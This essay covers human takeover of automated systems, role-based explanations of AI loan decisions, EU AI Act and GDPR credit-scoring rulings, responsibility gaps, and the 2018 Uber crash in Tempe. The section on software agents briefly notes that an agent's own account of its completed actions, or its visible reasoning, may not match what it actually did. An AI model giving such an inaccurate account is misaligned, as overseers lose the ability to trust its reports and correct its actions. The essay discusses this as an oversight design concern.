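| Illness severity | This patient is stable, or needs watching | This decision is urgent, or can wait |
| Patient summary | Why he is here and what has happened | The application, the score and the disputed payment |
| Action list | Repeat the blood test at midnight | Get a bank statement by Friday |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If his fever returns, start this drug | If the payment arrived, correct the file and run the score again |
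| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the plan and asks questions | The officer records what she will check and why |

Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced the protocol, together with training and observation of handoffs, in nine children's hospital training programmes. Across 10,740 admissions before and after the change, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 (30%). The conversations took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement did not come from talking longer.

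The study had no comparison hospitals over the same period, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. But the rate of harm that staff could not have prevented stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from the later patients being healthier. The five-part order was introduced with training, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

A car cannot use the protocol as it stands. At 130 km/h, it would travel more than 5 km during a handover of two and a half minutes. A patient can usually wait while two doctors talk, but someone or something has to steer the car throughout. The incoming doctor's summary also lets the outgoing doctor find and correct misunderstandings. A car that checks only a driver's hands and eyes has no similar way to test what the driver has understood.

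A deeper difference is that the outgoing doctor can often say what puzzles her about a patient, while a machine that hands over a case because something in it is unfamiliar may not be able to identify what it has missed. Its summary may leave out exactly that, so the bank's officer needs the original records too. For loan files and other slow decisions, the most useful parts to borrow are the contingency plans and the receiver's restatement, because both prepare a person for the case to turn out differently from the summary.

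### Software agents and half-finished work

People who use software agents often take control without the agent asking them to. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems. They distinguished interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user does part of the work or operates the agent's environment directly. They argue that the value of both depends on how the system handles actions in progress or just finished.

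Suppose a lender's agent has four tasks for one applicant. It has to correct her payment record, recalculate her score, send an approval letter and pay out €20,000. An officer presses stop after noticing that the bank statement belongs to someone else. The right response depends on where the agent is:

- **While it is changing the record:** It should finish the change or undo it completely, since a half-changed record could mislead everyone who reads it later.
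- **Before the letter goes out:** It should stop at once. The officer can restore the old record and score.
- **After the letter has gone out:** No rollback can unsend it. Someone has to write to the applicant, and the lender may have to honour what it promised.
- **While the payment is in progress:** The agent has to find out whether the bank has accepted the transfer. If it assumes the payment failed and a later run repeats it, the applicant could receive €40,000.

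Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 that each step of a long database transaction should have a compensating step, which the system runs if a later step fails. A compensating step cannot always restore the earlier state. For example, a letter of correction does not undo what the recipient did after reading the first letter. Designers can therefore have a person approve an agent's action beforehand when stopping the agent and compensating afterwards would not be enough.

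An officer who takes over also needs to know which actions the agent has completed, which are in progress and which she can still undo. The system should draw this list from its record of actions, not only from the agent's own account. Feng and colleagues warn that visible reasoning helps users only if it matches what the agent is doing.

They also describe a "watch mode", in which some agents require the user to supervise them directly on sensitive pages such as a bank's website. They caution that a user who is watching may not be paying attention, as Bainbridge would have expected. Their paper analyses interfaces and does not test whether any of them help people catch mistakes.

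### Giving control back to the machine

A handoff from the driver to the system can leave nobody in control if she presses the button and lets go of the wheel but the system does not start. Regulation 157 therefore allows the system to start only after a deliberate action by the driver, and only if she is belted and available, the car has passed its self-check, the data recorder is working, and the road and weather are suitable. If the system does not start, it must show her that it has not. While it is active, it must display a constant signal near her line of sight.

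The rules also guard against a partial handoff. If the driver brakes while her hands are off the wheel, she overrides the car's control of speed and triggers a takeover request, but the car keeps steering until she takes hold of the wheel. When the system switches off, it must not automatically enter a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed, because she might not know which tasks were now hers. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, she must restart the engine before using the system again.

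Pilots avoid confusion about who is flying by confirming each handover aloud. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends an exchange in which one pilot says that the other has the controls, the other confirms it, and the first repeats it. The first pilot keeps flying until the exchange is complete. A car's display can provide part of this confirmation, but only if the driver looks at it before letting go of the wheel.

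For a software agent, the greater risk is out-of-date information. Suppose an officer takes over the file of the applicant who scored 5, confirms with the applicant's bank that she made the disputed payment, and corrects the record, which raises her score to 8. If the officer then tells the agent to continue, it may follow its earlier plan and send a refusal. The agent should reread the file before it acts, and the officer can ask it to restate its plan, as an incoming doctor would. If the plan still includes a refusal letter, the officer can stop the agent before it sends the letter.

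## Who needs which explanation, and what they can do with it

No single explanation of a refused loan would suit everyone involved, so designers usually begin by sorting people into roles. An officer who takes over the loan file from a software agent needs the original records and a list of the steps the agent has completed. The applicant needs to know why the lender refused her and how to object. A regulator may never open her file, but may want to know whether the lender wrongly refuses many people like her.

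A role combines what its holder needs to know, what she may decide and whom she must answer to, but these do not always match. A junior loan officer may see exactly why an applicant's score is wrong but lack the power to change it, while the manager who can approve the loan has never read the file. A better explanation for the junior officer will not help the applicant unless the bank also lets the officer act on it.

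### Roles around a loan model

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. It identifies six roles and applies them to lending, among other cases. It also distinguishes explanations of particular outputs from transparency, meaning information about a system's inner workings and training data.

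| Role | In lending | Main aim | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or an outside developer | Improve the system | Explanations and transparency |
| Operator | Staff who deal with customers | Enter the right data and pass on useful results | Explanations, sometimes transparency |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the rules for using scores | Make good decisions | Explanations |
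| Decision-subject | The applicant | Understand, challenge or change the result | Explanations, sometimes transparency |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | Control the use of their data | Transparency |
| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | Check or investigate the system | Explanations and transparency |

Tomsett and colleagues class the employee who meets the applicant as an operator because senior staff have already decided what each score leads to. If the rule is to refuse everyone below 6, she only passes on the result. An officer who can approve the loan herself is both operator and executor. One way to find the executor is to ask who could have given this applicant a different answer. In medicine, that question may not identify the executor, and Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves. A doctor chooses which treatment to propose and answers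 for it to the professional authorities, but the patient decides whether to have it.

Designers can easily forget the data-subjects. Suppose a former customer asks the lender to delete his records. If the model is a neural network, its scores will stay the same until the lender retrains it. If the model compares each applicant with the most similar earlier ones, the deletion takes effect at once and may change another applicant's result. The former customer might want to know what effect the deletion would have before he asks for it.

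The roles also have conflicting aims. The lender may fear that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. An explanation by analogy, such as "we refused these three similar people", could expose other customers' data. Tomsett and colleagues therefore suggest giving each role a different level of access.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises such schemes for confusing what people know with what they need. Designers tend to reserve detailed, case-by-case tools for model builders, although an auditor with much less technical knowledge may want the same detail. The paper also finds that the schemes treat roles as fairly fixed. A loan applicant's needs change between applying and appealing, and she may be an accountant who knows more about finance than most applicants. Her role is a good guide to what she may decide and what the lender owes her, but it is safer to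 ask her what she already understands than to infer it from her role.

### One refusal and six recipients

Herrera and colleagues divide a role-specific explanation into its content (what information it gives), its form (how it presents that information) and its actionability (what the recipient can do next). The table applies these ideas to the applicant who scored 5 when she needed 6 and disputes the missed payment. In this example, the bank bought its scoring model from a supplier.

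| Recipient | What they receive | What they can do next | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A plain letter with her score, the data behind it and the effect of the missed payment | Send evidence, ask for a human review, appeal | Nobody, as long as her information is honest |
| Loan officer | The score, the original records and the applicant's objection | Check the payment, correct the file, approve the loan | Her manager |
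| Bank | Counts of objections, corrections and overruled scores | Change the threshold, the staffing or the supplier | Regulators, courts and customers |
| Supplier | An error report without the applicant's name | Repair the software and warn other lenders | The bank and regulators |
| Auditor | Stored inputs, model versions, results and explanations | Rerun cases and report faults | Whoever ordered the audit |
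| Regulator | Records showing how the bank meets each legal duty | Demand documents, order changes, impose penalties | The courts |

The letter could contain the right figures and still not be actionable if it gave no address for sending evidence. The officer has the opposite problem when she can correct the file but sees only the score.

If the payment record is wrong, an officer can't tell from one file whether the mistake was a one-off. Suppose 20 officers correct 40 payment records in a year, and 30 of the 40 applicants had recently changed banks. Each officer has made two corrections on average and would hardly notice a pattern, but the bank can find one by counting corrections by cause. The supplier can then look for a fault in the program that imports payment records. It needs the dates and error codes for this, but no names.

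The auditor has a different problem, because rerunning an old case may give a new answer. If the bank has since lowered its threshold from 6 to 5, the applicant's original score now leads to approval, and the refusal looks like an error. Tomsett and colleagues say that a system should store its explanations with its decisions, or be able to reproduce the original explanations exactly. Reproducing them can be expensive when a model keeps learning, since somebody has to preserve the earlier versions.

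A regulator may care more about what a system could do than about what it did. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, imagine a robot patrolling a nuclear waste store. Its operator asks why it went to one waypoint instead of another, and the software reports an obstacle it had recorded. An inspector asks why the robot can't go to a point too close to a waste drum. The software tests the instruction without moving the robot and reports which safety rule blocks it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system. A financial regulator could similarly submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's postcode.

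### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, also assigns duties by role. A provider supplies an AI system and a deployer uses it, so here the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. An overseer is the person assigned to watch the system and able to intervene. An affected person is someone whom the decision concerns or who bears its consequences. Assessing people's creditworthiness with AI generally counts as a high-risk use, which brings these articles into play:

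| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help people trace risks and monitor its operation |
| 13, information | Provider | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output, including its accuracy and known risks |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay alert to overreliance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system |
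| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint overseers with competence, training and authority, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system on them |
| 86, right to explanation | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone |

Under these articles, the supplier informs the bank and the bank informs the applicant, who has no direct claim on the supplier. A bank that bought a model it cannot inspect can explain its own procedure, but it can describe the main elements of a score only if the supplier has given it the means to do so.

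The articles also leave practical gaps. Article 12 requires a record of events but not of the explanation each person received, so an auditor may be unable to check whether that explanation was true. Six months is a short time to keep logs when disputes can last for years, although financial law may require banks to keep them longer. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of overreliance, but general warnings about AI errors did little to reduce overreliance in experiments.

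Most of these duties do not apply yet. High-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, reports that the rules for high-risk AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028. A lender in October 2026 therefore still has time to prepare for Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26.

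The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is among the Act's remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 remains and that the amendment postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system. On that basis, an applicant refused a loan could already demand an explanation. The lender might reply that a right concerning high-risk systems cannot begin before the rules for those systems do. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because data protection law may already entitle the applicant to an explanation.

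### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) on SCHUFA, a private German company that sells credit scores, made it much less safe for a bank to assume that Article 22 does not apply as long as an employee signs each refusal.

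A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

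The German court handling the dispute saw that this argument could leave OQ with nobody to ask. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed the gap by working through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court held that this word is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
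2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was automated profiling.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Producing the score is therefore itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a person gets credit. The most debatable condition is that there must be a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal commentary, notes that a score is not obviously a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

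Because the test relies on behaviour, the same score may count as a decision at one bank but not at another. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and the other refuses 70 after its officers have looked into each case. The scoring company has probably made a decision about the first bank's applicants, but the argument is much weaker for the second bank's. The passage that sets the test gives no percentage at which a score becomes determining. The call workers in Allegheny County investigated 66% of the reports that their screen labelled mandatory, so by this standard their score would look more like advice.

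Agreement rates can also mislead. Officers who study every file independently might still refuse 98 of 100 low scorers because the score is accurate. A bank could check whether officers are simply following the score by giving them practice files with altered scores. If their decisions follow the altered scores even when the records point the other way, the score is determining the outcome.

### What an explanation must convey

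In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered the content of an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court hearing her case, the score disclosed to her suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

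An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to have much more, including her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a one-year period, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU chose a different standard, under which the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in a form she can understand. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used and how. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not readily understand either. The complexity of the model does not excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data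 would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The loan score shows why an explanation must describe the formula the lender actually uses. If the lender claimed that income, missed payments and years in the job had equal weight, the applicant might conclude that one more year at work would offset a missed payment, when it really takes three. A better letter would list the three inputs, her score of 5, the threshold of 6, and the 8 she would have scored without the missed payment. Sending only the formula would be risky, even though it is short, because some applicants could not use it.

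The ruling gives CK less power to verify the explanation than the expert proposed. She can check her own data, since another part of Article 15 guarantees access to it, but the CJEU did not say she must receive other people's scores for comparison. If she suspects the explanation is false, she will probably need an authority or a court to investigate.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret has to give that part to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. SCHUFA told OQ that the weights were secret, but that claim would no longer be enough by itself to justify withholding them.

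### A document or an exchange

Neither judgment clearly says whether a lender has to answer follow-up questions. On the narrower reading, the lender only has to provide a document. Article 15 grants a right to information, and the CJEU asks for that information in a concise and intelligible form. One letter with a suitable counterfactual could meet the standard, and the ruling does not oblige the lender to calculate another. A letter could also provide the "clear and meaningful explanations" in Article 86 of the AI Act.

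The broader reading starts from the purpose of the explanation. When the GDPR permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, Article 22 entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. The CJEU says the explanation's main purpose is to let her respond and contest effectively. A letter saying that another €5,000 of income would have been enough gives little help to an applicant who wants to dispute a payment. On this reading, the lender has to answer whatever questions her challenge depends on. The GDPR's introductory text also mentions an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment", which could mean that she should receive new reasons after a person reviews her case.

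The wording supports the narrower reading for the explanation and the broader one for the challenge. A lender can probably comply by sending a good letter and then having an officer review the applicant's reply, with the power to change the result. It does not have to provide a chatbot or a what-if tool. But it cannot choose just any counterfactual, because one that steers the applicant away from her best objection would defeat the purpose the court described.

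These GDPR rights to a review belong to people facing solely automated decisions. If an officer weighs the whole file and treats the score as one piece of evidence, Article 22 may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would cover a decision based on the system's output, but it grants a right to an explanation, not a right to contest the decision. An applicant whose file is weighed by an officer could therefore have weaker rights under these two laws than someone refused automatically. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, narrows this difference. The directive lets consumers ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review when a credit check involves automated processing.

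### Whether each role should get only its own layer

The trade-secret ruling is a form of layered disclosure, in which different people see different amounts of information. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) defends layered disclosure in general. Under its LoBOX framework, everyone should understand enough to make or challenge the decisions that concern them, but nobody has to understand everything.

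They distinguish accidental opacity, which comes from avoidable causes such as poor documentation or institutional secrecy, from "per se" opacity, which comes from the complexity of the model itself. An organisation should reduce the accidental kind, set limits around the rest, and then rely on audits, review boards and certification to earn trust. In one of their illustrations, a welfare agency sends out automated rejections without reasons. After an audit, it adds specific grounds, references to the rules and a way to appeal, though the system itself stays complex. In another, a hospital uses a lung-scan model that even its developers can't interpret. The hospital doesn't let the model work alone. It documents each diagnosis and gives patients a plain explanation and the right to consult a human expert.

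The case for layers is strongest where full disclosure would overwhelm people with detail. Herrera and Calderón compare AI with vaccines, which people can reasonably trust without knowing the biochemistry. They answer those who consider explanation a moral right with an argument from Vaassen (2022) that people need to be able to challenge and respond to a decision, which does not require full access to the system's workings.

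One objection is that the organisation chooses what counts as suitable for each role. Herrera and Calderón themselves cite Hutson's warning about "explainability theater", in which an interface looks fair while it hides bias. Layers can make bias easier to hide, because each recipient sees only part of the information. LoBOX's distinction between accidental and irreducible opacity offers some protection. By the 2025 definition, a lender that hides a simple three-input formula is creating accidental opacity and should reduce it. But the later paper by Herrera and colleagues extends the measures for irreducible opacity to models closed for commercial reasons, which would let a company present its choice to keep a model closed as a technical limit.

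Another danger is that recipients get inconsistent explanations. A lender could tell an applicant that her income counted against her and tell a regulator that it was her greatest strength. Both statements would be faithful to the formula because they use different starting points, and neither recipient could detect the conflict. CK's case may be a real example. She received an account that suggested good credit, while the phone company received an assessment that led to a refusal.

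Explanations with different levels of detail are easier to defend if they all come from the same stored record and each states what it compares the applicant with. A short letter and a long technical file can then differ in detail without contradicting each other. Each recipient should also know that a fuller version exists and who can see it, and an auditor should be able to read all the versions together.

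The vaccine comparison also depends on institutions doing their job. The German data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after that complaint. In Vienna, a court found Dun & Bradstreet's explanation inadequate, but the enforcing authority later decided that the company had said enough, although it had added nothing. CK waited more than five years after the court's finding for a CJEU ruling, and the dispute then went back to the national court, as the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out. Few people would persist that long over a contract worth €10 a month, so an applicant needs enough information to contest a refusal before she has to rely on an institution.

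### Time, skill and authority at work

A right to a human review also depends on working practices inside the bank. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice. Employees develop conventions about what their colleagues expect, and these can differ from the written procedure. For example, a bank may authorise officers to overrule the score while everyone there knows that managers question those who do it often.

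Herrmann's cases come from predictive maintenance, where AI forecasts when machines will need repair, so they do not show how lenders behave. But his account of what workers need applies fairly well to loan officers. They need freedom to decide how to use an output, feedback on their performance, and tasks that exercise their skills. An officer who never learns what happened to the loans she approved despite a poor score is unlikely to get better at overruling the score.

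An officer may have the formal power to correct a record but hardly ever have time to use it. With one minute per file, she gets through 480 files in an eight-hour day. If one file in ten needs a 20-minute check of the payment records, the checks alone would take 16 hours. With eight minutes per file, she would have 60 files a day, and the six checks would take two hours, leaving almost seven minutes for each of the other files.

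Skill and authority often belong to different people. The supplier's engineers understand the model but cannot approve a loan, and senior managers can change the threshold but may never see a disputed payment. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), a study of industry practice, found that the people who build, test and use models negotiated what interpretability should mean at different stages of a project. The applicant usually takes no part in that negotiation, but her objections can influence it if the bank records them and passes them on.

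Herrmann describes specialists who interpret AI output together, adapt their workflows and refine the rules for improving the system. In a bank, officers might meet each month to compare the files they had corrected. They could notice that 30 of the 40 applicants with wrong payment records had recently changed banks. A manager with the authority to call the supplier would also need to attend.

Herrmann suggests that organisations can either use only highly reliable AI or accept less reliable systems and compensate with strict human oversight. A lender that chooses a cheaper, less reliable model has to budget for its officers' time as part of the model's price. A regulator could check whether the lender has done so by asking how many minutes officers spend on each objection, how many objections reach someone who can change the result, and how often the result changes.

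## Who answers for a joint decision

A bank that gives its loan officers one minute per file will sooner or later refuse an applicant for missing a payment she actually made. If the supplier's program imported the wrong record, the officer clicked "refuse", and a manager set the time limit, asking who is responsible can mean four different things, and each may have a different answer.

| Question | What it asks | In the disputed loan |
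|---|---|---|
| What caused the harm? | Which acts or faults made a difference to the outcome | The import program, the officer's click and the time limit |
| Who is culpable? | Who deserves blame because they should have known better and could have acted otherwise | The manager, if officers had warned him that a minute was too short |
| Who is liable? | Who must pay compensation or accept a legal penalty | The bank, where the law makes it answer for its staff and suppliers |
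| Who is accountable? | Who must explain and justify their conduct to someone who can judge it | The officer to her manager, and the bank to its regulator |

A driver whose brakes fail without warning may cause a crash without being culpable. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. People can also be accountable and turn out to have done nothing wrong, since others find out by questioning them.

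In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the forum can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. A bank that publishes a report on its scoring model has explained itself, but the report, like any static explanation, does not make the bank accountable in this sense, because it gives nobody a way to ask questions or act on the answers.

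Bovens also discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that no single person seems to answer for it. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member equally, or each person for their own part. In the loan case, the last option is the fairest, but it requires good evidence of what each person knew and did.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

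Some philosophers think that learning systems create harms for which no evidence could identify a responsible person. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and enough knowledge of what might happen.
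2. A learning system gets part of its behaviour from data and experience, so neither its makers nor its users can predict or control what it does in each new case.
3. The system cannot be responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.
4. So when the system does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap in responsibility. Sparrow went further and argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

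The argument is weak where it infers insufficient knowledge from unpredictable behaviour. A lender cannot predict which applicants its model will misjudge, but it may know that the model misjudges 12 in every 100. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. Not knowing about a particular error excuses only people who took reasonable care over the risk of errors in general. The argument therefore holds in far fewer cases, those where everyone was careful and the system still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

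Peter Königs (2022) doubts that even these cases should cause much concern. He asks those who believe in the gap to specify when it occurs and to explain why it would be bad. People already live with accidents for which nobody is to blame, and insurance can compensate the victims. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a gap at all. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. This is probably true, but people can also adapt the practice by blaming whoever is easiest to blame.

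Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think participants in the debate have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, illustrated here with lending and housing.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | A rare data fault harms an applicant despite careful testing |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own actions | An officer cannot say why she followed the score |
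| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from a public body | A housing agency cannot explain a score that it bought |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent a harm, and are able and willing to | The bank assumes that the supplier tested the payment import, and the supplier assumes that the bank did |

Interactive explanation could help with the two accountability gaps, since it helps the officer and the agency answer when others question them. If no one is culpable, explanation cannot change that. The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to close, because the bank and the supplier can agree in writing who tests the import before anyone applies for a loan.

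### The person nearest the controls

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite failure, in which people find someone to blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, where public accounts stressed the pilots' errors more than the design that left them poorly prepared.

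Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people assign blame when a person and a machine share the driving. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian, and either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might therefore underreact to faults in automated cars, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than verdicts.

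This supports part of Elish's claim. A mistake by the human seems to draw attention away from the machine's mistake, although whether people blame the human depends on the facts. However, participants read short descriptions, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence about a company's decisions might judge differently.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the timing of the last seconds in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

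| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, but did not predict that she would enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her |
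| 1.2 | It calculated that a collision was imminent, and held back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. The car was then travelling at 40.5 mph and was less than four metres from Herzberg.

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered them. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent braking. The system gave no alert when the delay began, and if it could not avoid a collision, it would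 not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

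The responsibility-gap argument does not fit these facts well. The system's failure to classify Herzberg may have been hard to predict, but engineers had chosen to discard the tracking history, delay the braking and disable the Volvo system. Several people had both control and knowledge, so the difficulty is dividing responsibility among them.

Vasquez had some of that control. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez was looking down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records showed the phone was streaming video throughout the trip. Police had determined she was watching an episode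 of *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Her lawyers later argued that she had been reading work messages on a second phone while the programme played.

Uber's supervision had failed too. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two. According to METRO Magazine's summary of the findings, managers could review video of their operators but rarely did. Of ten random frames from the moving part of Vasquez's last trip, three or four on average would have shown her looking down. If earlier trips were similar, a supervisor could have found the problem in a few minutes.

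The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It also found that Vasquez's distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less when it seldom fails. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent others and does not assign blame, so its finding of probable cause is not a verdict.

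The legal consequences were much less evenly spread, and Vasquez was the only person a criminal court punished. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

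Calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone is therefore only half right. It was fair to hold her culpable, because she had a clear duty to watch the road, could have stopped the car, and made herself less able to do so. But the company had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, had not checked whether she was doing it, and had removed the systems that might have compensated. Letting her bear the criminal blame alone ignored most of the decisions that made her inattention fatal.

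### A driver with two seconds' warning

Meaningful human control is meant to be the kind of control that makes it fair to hold people responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the need to avoid a pedestrian. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

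Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 130 km/h is two seconds from a stationary lorry when it signals the driver, who is reading, to take over. The lorry is 72 metres away, and the car needs that whole distance to stop even with very hard braking of 9 m/s², so the driver would have to brake fully the instant the signal came. If she takes one second to react, the car hits the lorry at about 92 km/h. Takeovers in experiments take 2.7 seconds on average, by which time the car would already have hit the lorry.

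This driver can brake but cannot stop in time, so she lacks control in the full sense. The system also fails the tracking condition, because it does not respond to a lorry as a reason to stop. Its behaviour may still be traceable to someone, such as an engineer who knew that the car might hand over control two seconds before a collision and approved it anyway. That engineer understood the system and could have changed it. Under the theory, responsibility therefore moves from the driver to the manufacturer, which seems right.

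If the car is at Level 2 instead, the same two-second warning matters much less, because the lorry may have been visible for ten seconds. The relevant time is how long an attentive driver would have had to react, as in the NTSB's calculation for Tempe. A short warning excuses a driver who was allowed to look away, but it may not excuse one who was supposed to be watching the road.

Even an attentive Level 2 driver may not understand the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026), 16 American drivers of partly automated cars described how they thought their cars worked. One said his car swerved around a deer but drove straight through large boxes and potholes. Another concluded that his avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. A third believed that on empty roads the system did not get enough input to keep going.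 These guesses are sensible, but the drivers had no way to check them. The sample was small and mostly Tesla owners, so the study cannot show how common such guesses are.

Tracing can also fail because knowledge is divided. At Uber, the delay in braking was defensible if an alert operator was ready to step in, and using a single operator was more defensible if the car could handle emergencies. Each decision relied on a safeguard that the other had weakened. If the people who made these decisions did not discuss them with each other, nobody understood the whole system, even though someone had decided on each part. This is a good reason to require one named person to approve the combined design.

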